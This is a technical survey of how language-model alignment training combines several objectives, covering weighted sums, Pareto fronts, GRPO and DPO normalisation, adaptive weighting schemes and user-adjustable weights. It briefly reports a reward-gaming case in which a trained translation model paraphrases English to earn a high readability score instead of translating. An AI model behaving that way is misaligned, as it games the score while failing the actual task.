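# Adaptive weights and staged curricula in training language models on several alignment objectives

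## How several objectives are combined in one training run

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. A second stage, called post-training or alignment, shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, declines dangerous requests and admits what it does not know. Developers want all of these, but they can conflict. For example, a model could avoid harm by refusing every awkward question, but it would then be useless. Each aim is an objective with its own score or set of examples, and each objective has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts in the training signal.

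Developers usually choose the weights before training and keep them fixed. Researchers have proposed two alternatives. Adaptive weighting recomputes the weights during training from measurements of the model. A staged curriculum arranges the training in a planned order, usually from easier to harder material. Some proposals move from general good behaviour to higher-level moral reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether either method is worth the added complexity, and the disagreement depends on details of how training combines objectives.

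### Preference pairs and reward models

Developers collect comparisons between responses because they have no formula for helpfulness. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. A reward model is a network that learns from many such pairs to give any response a single score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a human labeller prefers the first response to the second. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of one means about a 73 per cent chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response.

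Only the differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt matter, because adding the same amount to all of them changes no prediction. The training procedure also doesn't determine how many points of harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth, so the weights have to set this. Some objectives, such as following a required format, need no reward model because a simple rule can check them.

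A model trained to maximise a learned score can drift towards odd responses that are unlike the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores wrongly. Developers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy usually made just before this phase, and subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the copy's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the penalty keeps the model's responses varied and within the range that the reward model scores accurately.

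### GRPO and DPO

Two training methods recur throughout this subject. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, receives scores, and shifts its probabilities towards the responses that scored well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a second network to estimate how good a response ought to be. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt the model writes a group of G responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath run), the scores are r1 to rG, and each response gets an advantage, which is its score relative to its companions:

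Ai = (ri − mean(r1, …, rG)) / std(r1, …, rG)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Four responses with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 receive advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The size of each update is limited, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model still applies. With several objectives, the common approach is to add up the scores and then normalise the total.

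Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses during training. It works on the preference pairs themselves. For a prompt x with a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / πref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / πref(y⁻ | x)] )

where π is the probability the model gives a response, πref is the probability the reference model gives it, σ is the logistic function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. At the outset the two models are identical, both ratios equal one, and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.31 once the better response has gained ten units of log-probability on the worse one. The reference model serves as the baseline here. What lowers the loss is a change relative to the reference,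 so a good response that was already likely counts for nothing until the model makes it likelier still, or its rival less so.

A developer can give each objective its own set of preference pairs and multiply the loss on each set by a weight. DPO also weights individual pairs, which is easy to confuse with weighting objectives. Rafailov and colleagues show that each DPO update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. This weighting does not depend on which objective a pair belongs to.

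### The weighted sum and the Pareto front

Turning several scores into one number is known as scalarization, and its commonest form is the weighted sum

s = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + … + wK rK

for K objectives. By convention, as in *Meta-Aligner* (2026), no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller is too much. Response A gives exact figures, while response B gives a general warning and suggests a pharmacist. The scores below are invented for illustration.

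| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exact figures | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| B, general warning | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Training pushes the model towards A under the first weighting and towards B under the second, although the responses themselves have not changed. The preference switches when the weight on helpfulness passes about 0.56.

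A response can score higher than another on one objective and lower on a second. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In training, each outcome is a whole model, measured by its average score on every objective. A developer can trace part of the front by training one model for each of many weightings of the objectives.

Weighted sums can reach only part of the front, however, because they miss points that lie in a dent. Suppose a third response, C, scores 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness. C is on the front, since A is less harmless and B is less helpful. But no choice of weights makes C the winner, because it beats A only when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.44 and beats B only when that weight is above 0.67. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes this as a well-known limit of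 the method and lists alternatives, one of which is to maximise a single objective subject to a floor on the others. Asking for the most helpful response with harmlessness of at least 0.5 selects C. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, treat the limit as a central argument against fixed weights. How much it matters in practice depends on how dented the fronts of real language models are, which the theorem does not settle.

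### The stated weight and the effective weight

A reward's influence on training depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight, so a weight of 0.5 does not guarantee half of the influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that when uncorrelated rewards are simply added, the correlation between each reward and GRPO's advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the model in effect trains on the second even though both have the same weight.

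In their translation experiment, they trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model paraphrased the English instead of translating it into Japanese, and the output scored 0.99 for readability. This is an example of interference, where training on a combined score improves some objectives while others get worse.

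Normalising the total reward also loses information. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two responses scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other passes one test or both. They instead normalise each reward separately, then add the resulting advantages using the weights. A weight can therefore apply to the rewards before normalisation or to the advantages after it, and the same number has a different effect in each case. Even with separate normalisation, Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often maximises the easy one whatever the weights. Comparisons of weighting schemes need to account for this, because a scheme may do better only by correcting a bad scale that a better fixed setting would also have corrected.

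### Four things that can change during training

Papers on "dynamic" or "staged" training alter different parts of the process, often several at once. Four of them need separating.

The weights on the objectives are the most direct control. Adjusting them changes how the training signal ranks the same responses to the same prompts, as in the painkiller example.

Developers can also balance objectives through the mix of training data. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large bilingual model for which safety examples make up about 0.9 per cent of the nine million used in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate good answers. This share acts much like a weight, though no weight is set explicitly. In DPO, doubling the number of harmlessness pairs in each batch has about the same effect as doubling the weight on their loss. In GRPO, changing the data share and changing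 the weight have different effects, because a developer can score every response on every objective, whatever the prompt.

Training can also be divided into stages, each with its own data, objective or reference model, and the order of the stages can vary. Two runs can use the same data overall and differ only in the order they use it. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage that trains general behaviour, including safety boundaries, and a second that trains specialist skills such as programming. The second stage also includes general instructions from the first at a fixed ratio, so this recipe changes both the order and the mix.

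Finally, the reference model can be updated during training. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that a fixed reference can limit performance because it penalises any departure from the starting model. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference, either by blending in a little of the current model at every step or by replacing it with the current model after a set number of steps. On a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate by 8.4 per cent over ordinary DPO with the same preference data and form of loss.

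If a moving reference can improve a model on its own, then the gains from a staged method that also resets its reference between stages may come from the reset. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) combines easy-to-hard ordering, separate stages and reference updates, and includes comparison runs that use only some of these. Without such runs, a before-and-after comparison cannot show which component caused the improvement.

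### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive weights

Fixed weights are chosen before training and never change. Scheduled weights change according to a plan set in advance. For example, a developer might raise the weight on harmlessness steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 over the first thousand steps, regardless of how the model is doing. Adaptive weights are recomputed during training from measurements of the model, such as the spread of its rewards or the direction in which each objective would change the model's parameters. A Lagrange multiplier is an adaptive weight tied to a limit. It rises while the model violates the limit and falls while the model meets it.

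A different line of research, which includes *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), trains one model to accept a preference over objectives that users state when they use it, so they can adjust the trade-off after training. This approach still needs a rule for choosing which weightings to train on.

Models learn objectives at different speeds, so a weight that suits the start of training may not suit the end. When Lu and colleagues trained on one objective at a time, for example, brevity reached its best level well before clarity did. It is less clear how the weight should change as an objective is learned. If every response in a group passes a test, that test adds the same amount to every total, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the mean, so a fully learned objective stops affecting training without any change to its weight. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that real objectives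 rarely get that far. Small random differences remain among the scores, and normalising each reward separately scales them up to the same size as the real differences in an objective the model is still learning. On that argument, the weight on a nearly learned objective should fall. But the model may also need continued pressure to stay good at what it has learned, which is a reason to leave the weight unchanged.

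### Four meanings of stability

Advocates of adaptive weights and of curricula both say that their methods make training more stable. "Stable" can refer to four different properties, and evidence that a method improves one of them does not show that it improves the others.

A smooth training curve means that scores rise without sudden drops or collapse. Liu and colleagues report a failure in a GRPO run on mathematics, where the reward for correct answers began to decline after about 400 steps. However, a curve can also be uneven while the model improves. In the staged runs of Kumar and colleagues, the gap between safe and unsafe responses jumps upward at the stage boundaries, when the reference model changes.

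A random seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of examples. A small spread in results across seeds means that repeating a run with a different seed gives nearly the same result. Measuring the spread takes several runs. Liu and colleagues show five for their tool-calling experiment, and Kumar and colleagues average over three. Lu and colleagues noticed large differences in speed between identical runs of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method. For both the baselines and their own method, they repeated each run three times and reported the one that converged fastest, which treats the methods equally but hides the spread.

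The third property is that the weights stay stable, neither giving one objective almost all the weight nor cycling back and forth. Fixed weights have this property automatically. Lu and colleagues prove that, under their gradient-based rule, the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes of the weight updates add up to a finite total. The bound comes mainly from this condition, which makes the updates shrink toward zero, so the weights settle whether or not they have reached a good balance.

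Retention is how much of an objective learned earlier survives later training on another. Severe loss is called catastrophic forgetting. *DeepSeekMath* reports a clear case in a small model trained on code and then mathematics. After the code stage, the model solved 25.0 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test; after the mathematics stage, it solved 12.2 per cent. A model trained on both together solved 29.3 per cent, but was worse at mathematics without tools, scoring 12.1 per cent on the MATH test against 15.3 for the staged model. The order of the stages can also matter. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found far worse forgetting when general chat came before mathematics than when it came after. Each stage of such a run may have a smooth training curve even while the model is forgetting, because the curve tracks only what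 the model is learning at the time.

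## The case for keeping weights fixed

Defenders of fixed weights argue that a weight expresses a judgement about values, which no measurement taken during training can show to be wrong. A developer who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness 0.4 is willing to give up one and a half points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness. Suppose an algorithm in the painkiller example raises the weight on helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.7 because the model is slow to learn it. The answer with exact figures then scores higher than the general warning, although nobody decided that it should.

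A fixed target is also easier to audit. In the notation of *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), training with weights w looks for the policy π that maximises

Jw(π) = w1 E[r1] + … + wK E[rK] − f(π)

A policy is the model treated as a rule that assigns each response a probability, E[ri] is its average score on objective i, and f is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Anyone with the reward models, the reference model and the weights can compare two finished models by their penalized weighted scores. In each fixed-weight baseline that Lu and colleagues ran, three numbers specify the weighting, such as 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 each for brevity and clarity. Reproducing an adaptive run also requires the update rule and the measurements fed into it, which can differ from seed to seed.

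This argument from values is weaker when the developer cares about a particular outcome and not about the rate at which one objective is traded for another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that doubling the reward for electricity production need not double a power system's output. They describe the usual practice, in which engineers guess at a reward and adjust it until the resulting behaviour seems acceptable. They object that this leaves engineers to guess at the preferences of the people who should be deciding, such as a government. A weight found by trial and error is only a tuning setting, and an algorithm might tune it better. The argument supports keeping a weight fixed only if somebody chose that weight as a statement of priorities.

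### Can a weighted sum reach the whole front?

The main technical objection to fixed weights is that maximizing a weighted sum can't select responses where the Pareto front curves inward. Suppose three responses have scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third response never has the highest sum, even though neither of the others beats it on both objectives.

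But a model that flips a fair coin between the first two responses averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. Similarly, in the painkiller example, the compromise C scored 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, while an even mix of A and B averages 0.7 and 0.65. If mixtures are allowed and only averages matter, C is no longer on the front, so it doesn't matter that a weighted sum misses it.

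A language model samples its responses, so it can mix them at random. For a single prompt, its average score on each objective is the average of the responses' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, meaning that it includes every point on the line between any two responses' scores. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregular in tasks with many steps. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that they are convex there too, provided the policy can choose its actions at random. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, with K objectives, a mixture of at most K non-random policies is enough to optimise any combination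 of the averages that rises with each of them.

Even when suitable weights exist, they may be hard to use. With equal weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a weighted sum of 0.5, so every bias of the coin is equally good and training could end at any of them. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, only (1, 0) is optimal. Lu, Herman and Yu attribute the poor results of weighted sums in practice to this sensitivity and to the tendency of most algorithms to favour non-random policies. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues also find that weights can give poor control over the result even when they can reach every point (*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, 2024). They prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each objective. *SURF* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but chooses the weights so that the results of repeated runs are spread evenly along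 the front.

Lu, Herman and Yu solve the sensitivity problem by adding a bonus for randomness. This rounds off the flat edges of the front, so that each set of weights has one best outcome and a small change in the weights moves that outcome only slightly. In language model training, the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model has a similar effect. The DPO paper explains that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(s/β) and rescales the results to add up to one, where s is the weighted sum and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 0.2. With equal weights, the best policy produces them 38, 38 and 23 per cent of the time; with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the figures are 58, 21 and 21 per cent.

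Lu and colleagues, who favour adaptive weights, also argue that the relationship between a network's parameters and its average scores is highly non-convex, so no single fixed weighting can reach the best trade-offs. The convexity theorem covers all possible policies, but gradient descent on a particular network may not reach them all, so changing the weights during training might help the search. This is a claim about optimisation, which the geometry of weighted sums does not prove, and testing it requires experiments that compare fixed and adaptive weights.

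### When each response must be balanced

The coin flip doesn't help when every response has to be balanced. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traveller who might want to balance cost and comfort on each daily journey or on average over a long period. Someone who asks about painkillers reads only one answer, and choosing at random between exact figures and a general warning doesn't make that answer balanced.

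The technical name for this criterion is expected scalarised return, which Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, set out to maximise. It combines the scores within each outcome first and averages afterwards. Suppose the combined score is the lower of the two:

| Policy | Average scores | Lower of the two averages | Average of each response's lower score |
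|---|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is best if the developer averages each objective's scores across responses before combining them, and the third response is best if the developer combines the scores within each response first. Adaptive weights do not remove the problem, because at any moment either (1, 0) or (0, 1) still has the highest weighted sum. The developer needs a different rule for combining the scores within a response, such as taking the lower score or requiring a minimum on one objective, and can also fix that rule before training.

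### Normalisation as the source of the trouble

Defenders of fixed weights can also argue that some of the failures blamed on the weights come from how GRPO normalises rewards. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, keeps the weights fixed and normalises each reward separately before the weighted sum. It then normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

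This example uses an invented group of four responses to a mathematics problem, scored by two equally weighted tests, one for correctness and one for format. The GDPO column shows the values before the batch step.

| Response | Correct | Right format | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
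| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO gives the only correct answer the same advantage as two wrong answers in the right format, because all three have a total reward of 1. GDPO gives the correct answer a larger advantage, because passing a test counts for more when fewer responses in the group pass it. But with equal weights, GDPO gives every response an advantage of zero in a group of three where two pass only the first test and one passes only the second, because each response's normalised scores on the two tests are opposites. Liu and colleagues say that the advantages in this case are non-zero.

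In the tool-calling experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO over five runs. It used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard competition test, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

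| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but all three models were less accurate on AIME than before training. On the four easier mathematics tests, the two methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. On programming problems with three rewards, pass rates were similar, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses broke the length limit less often. Other researchers have since adopted GDPO, including for search-based reasoning in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) and for improving image prompts in *APE* (2026).

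Better normalisation did not make the weights a reliable control. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-long responses hardly changed, because the length limit was much easier to satisfy than correctness. A clear effect appeared only at 0.25. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, above its starting point, while the share of over-long responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Changing the weight now had a steady effect. This supports the case for fixed rules, though the rule that worked added a condition to the weighted sum.

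GDPO also weakens the claim that fixed weights give a fixed target. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, note that the scale of each normalised reward depends on the group of responses, so training need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the original rewards. Even with fixed weights, the number of points of harmlessness that offset a point of helpfulness varies from prompt to prompt. They tested their own method with and without GDPO's separate normalisation. Separate normalisation gave better trade-offs overall on helpfulness and harmlessness for all four models, on mathematics with extra instructions for two of four, and on a rewriting task for neither of two. They suggest that normalisation helps when rewards have very different scales, but can upset the balance between rewards that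 already share a scale.

### Letting the user choose the weights

If a weight is a value judgement, someone has to be entitled to make it, and people disagree about what it should be. A single model that accepts any weights at the time of use lets each user set them, so the developer doesn't have to pick one compromise for everyone, and no algorithm changes the user's choice.

Karouzos and Aletras train such a model with LambdaMix, which keeps the original model frozen and trains one adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each objective. Each training step mixes the adapters in proportions set by the weights λ. The mixed model writes a group of responses, and the update weights their normalised rewards by the same λ. Training starts with equal weights and gradually brings in more extreme ones. After training, the user can change λ to get a different mixture.

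Hypervolume measures the overall quality of a method's trade-offs as the area of score combinations that at least one of its settings matches or beats. On helpfulness and harmlessness with the model Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix reached a hypervolume of 0.874, against 0.776 for the best rival, which puts the weights in the prompt. Moving the weights from one extreme to the other changed LambdaMix's average helpfulness by 1.93 points and harmlessness by 1.98, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for the rival. Varying only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights during training left a range of less than 0.2 on both objectives, so the method depends on varying them together. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

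A single LambdaMix run used 32,000 training responses, while five separate models with fixed weights used 160,000 in total. At equal weights, the LambdaMix model also scored higher than all the separately trained models on both objectives. But even when the weights control the average scores, they may not control the scores of each answer. For one question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8 as the weight on helpfulness increased from 0 to 0.5 to 1.

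*Which Preferences to Train On?* puts the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and focuses on which weights to use in training. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but with humour and helpfulness the model's range of trade-offs collapsed. The paper's method, MAESTRO, therefore uses an adversary, a second algorithm that keeps shifting the distribution of training weights towards those on which the model performs worst. The distribution adapts during training, but a request for 80% harmlessness still means the same thing, so an algorithm can choose which weights to train on without choosing what the finished model should value.

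On harmlessness and helpfulness with a Llama 2 7B model, MAESTRO's lowest weighted score at any setting was 0.76, against 0.41 for the best alternative. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate models. The performance advantage mostly disappeared on a summarisation task, where MAESTRO's hypervolume of 1.478 was within random variation of the 1.470 for Bone Soups, a method that merges separately trained models. The two summarisation rewards were nearly independent, so there was little trade-off to learn.

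Letting users set the weights also has risks. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could lower the harmlessness weight to get harmful responses, and they recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. The developer must then decide how far each weight can move, which is another value judgement made in advance.

Some pairs of objectives don't need an adjustable weight. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether two measurements that take little compute could identify these pairs before training. One is the conflict rate, which is how often the two objectives prefer different responses in the preference data. The other is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on responses from the reference model. For each pair, which always included helpfulness, they then trained models at several fixed weights with a two-objective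 version of DPO and checked whether both scores improved.

| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.03 | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Brevity | 0.77 | 0.16 | None |

These results come from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight, so offering users a choice between them would be what Tsoi and Dönmez call a false choice. But brevity and helpfulness traded off, so it makes sense to let users adjust the balance between them.

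The measurements failed on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. Honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following each had a correlation above 0.8 with helpfulness, yet no weight improved both objectives in any of these pairs. Much of the apparent conflict came from long, repetitive responses. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses from the same models with limits on repetition, the responses were less than half as long and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They trained each model with only one random seed. Because the scores came from reward models, they also could not tell whether the responses had improved or the reward models had been penalizing repetition.

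## Weights that follow reward statistics

The easiest measurements for an adaptive rule to use are the scores that training already produces. Each batch of a GRPO run gives an average and a spread for each objective, and simple arithmetic turns these into new weights. A low average may mean that an objective deserves more weight because the model has the most left to learn there, or that extra weight would be wasted because the model is not learning that objective at all. Researchers have built methods on both interpretations, and these methods can change the weights in opposite directions given the same scores.

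### Relative spread

SAW (stage-aware dynamic weighting), the method of He and colleagues, treats an objective as unfinished while its scores still vary a lot relative to their average. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. At every training step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It scores all the responses in the batch on each objective. If an objective can have negative scores, it shifts them so that the lowest possible score is just above zero.
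2. It divides each objective's standard deviation by its mean.
3. It sets each weight to that objective's share of the total of these ratios. If all the ratios are close to zero, it uses equal weights.
4. It applies the weights, either to the rewards or to the advantages.

With GRPO, the weights multiply the raw rewards before the algorithm adds and normalises them. With GDPO, the variant that normalises each reward separately, the weights multiply the normalised advantages. The algorithm also multiplies every weight by the number of objectives so updates keep their usual size. Nothing carries over from one step to the next.

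He et al. give a four-response example in which separate normalisation magnifies the noise in a nearly learned objective. Random fluctuations of 0.05 become advantages of 1.41, close to the 1.73 for a real difference on the other objective. With equal weights, this noise reverses the order of two responses. SAW would shrink the noisy objective's weight, because fluctuations of 0.05 are small compared with an average reward near 1.

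They tested SAW on tool calling, where a model must choose the right software function and fill in its parameters. One reward measured the call's format and the other its correctness. In a GRPO run with equal weights, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero for most of that time before it began to climb. With SAW, the format reward reached its plateau sooner. The second task was summarising Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for conciseness, each out of 10. The table gives accuracy in per cent for tool calling and the total out of 20 for summaries. The last column shows a rival method that computes weights from gradients.

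| Task and model size | Base method | Equal fixed weights | SAW | Gradient-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | GRPO | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.41 |
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | GDPO | 33.82 | 34.02 | 33.93 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | GRPO | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.60 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | GDPO | 35.58 | 36.62 | 36.43 |
| Summaries, 1.5 billion | GRPO | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.76 |
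| Summaries, 1.5 billion | GDPO | 18.80 | 19.07 | 18.94 |

SAW came first in all six comparisons, but on tool calling its lead over equal weights ranged from 0.08 to 1.04 points. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations for each figure, which reduces noise from testing but not variation between training runs. On summaries, GDPO with equal fixed weights scored 18.80, the same as GRPO with SAW, so better normalisation alone gave the same improvement. The same Gemini model scored the summaries in training and in evaluation, so part of the gain could come from a closer fit to how that model scores.

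SAW's clearest advantage is that it adds little training time. On the smaller model, a training step took 69.5 seconds with GRPO, 70.1 with SAW and 179.8 with the gradient-based rule. Across all settings, SAW took 0.9 to 2.7 per cent longer per step than GRPO, and the gradient-based rule took 159 to 189 per cent longer.

For a pass-or-fail test that a share p of responses passes, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p). This is 0.33 when 90 per cent pass, 1 when half pass and 9.95 when 1 per cent pass, so a test that the model almost never passes gets nearly all the weight. If no response passes, the spread and the weight are both zero. SAW also measures the spread over the whole batch, which mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. GRPO learns only from the latter. An objective with easy and hard prompts can therefore have a large coefficient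 even when the responses to each prompt all score the same.

He et al. used only two objectives in each experiment and left three or more for later work. Their method lets developers set priorities by multiplying each SAW weight by a fixed weight, but the SAW weights can reverse those priorities. For example, if a developer gives objective A twice the fixed weight of objective B, and SAW gives A 0.22 and B 0.78, A gets only 36 per cent of the total weight.

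### Room for improvement

A more direct way to find objectives with room to improve is to measure how far each average score is from the top of its scale. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SA-MRPO, which multiplies each fixed weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average score rescaled to run from 0 at the lowest possible score to 1 at the highest, and γ sets how strongly the weight responds to s. When γ is zero, SA-MRPO reduces to GDPO with fixed weights. In a related rule from *JudgePanel* (2026), the developer sets a target score for each reward, and the weight grows with the gap between the target and the current average.

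*DVAO* (2026) uses the standard deviation without dividing by the mean. Its weight for an objective is that objective's share of the total spread within a group of responses, after multiplying by any fixed weights. Multiplying by the standard deviation undoes the separate normalisation, so the responses within a group end up in the same order as under ordinary GRPO, and only the size of the update differs.

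Wang and colleagues compared these rules by training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to give correct mathematical answers and keep them short. The length reward falls to zero at 2,048 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 42.6% | 487 |
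| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

This comparison is better evidence for SAW than its developers' own results because a competing group ran it, with two or three training seeds per method. SAW was 14 points more accurate than GRPO at almost the same answer length. Its lead over GDPO is harder to interpret because GDPO's answers were much shorter. A smaller fixed weight on length might have produced the same mix of accuracy and length, but the comparison did not test this. SA-MRPO leads SAW by 2.5 points, but the standard deviations across seeds are 2.1 and 1.7, so their order is uncertain.

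In 15 comparisons on mathematics with Qwen models, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12, but its answers exceeded the length limit more often in 10. Wang and colleagues note that their rule has no constraint to preserve what the model has already learned.

### Recent progress

Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, take the opposite view of where effort should go. They give more weight to objectives on which the model is currently improving, on the reasoning that further training there will bring the largest gains. Their method keeps a moving average μ and a moving standard deviation σ of each objective's scores, and defines the reliable gain as

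Q = (μ now − βσ now) − (μ before − βσ before)

where β is 0.1. Subtracting a little of the spread is meant to discount unreliable improvements. A constant spread cancels out, however, so an objective with noisy scores loses nothing unless they become noisier.

The new weights maximise the sum of each weight times its reliable gain, minus a penalty for moving away from the old weights. The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. Without it, the best choice would put all the weight on the fastest-improving objective. With it, the solution is

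new wi = wi exp(ηQi) / (w1 exp(ηQ1) + … + wK exp(ηQK))

where η, the step size, is 3 in the main experiments. An objective with a larger gain than the others has its weight multiplied by a larger factor, and the division makes the weights add up to one.

SPARD also changes how much each type of data counts. Zhi and colleagues sorted about 5,400 user prompts into code, knowledge questions, text transformation and creative writing. For each type of prompt and each objective, the method measures how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt. Wide variation gives training a clearer contrast to learn from. If responses to creative prompts vary widely in fluency, and fluency has a high weight, then creative prompts count for more in the loss. The weights changed in an order that resembles a curriculum, though nobody planned it. Text transformation had the highest weight at first, code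 peaked early and then declined, and knowledge questions and creative writing gained weight later.

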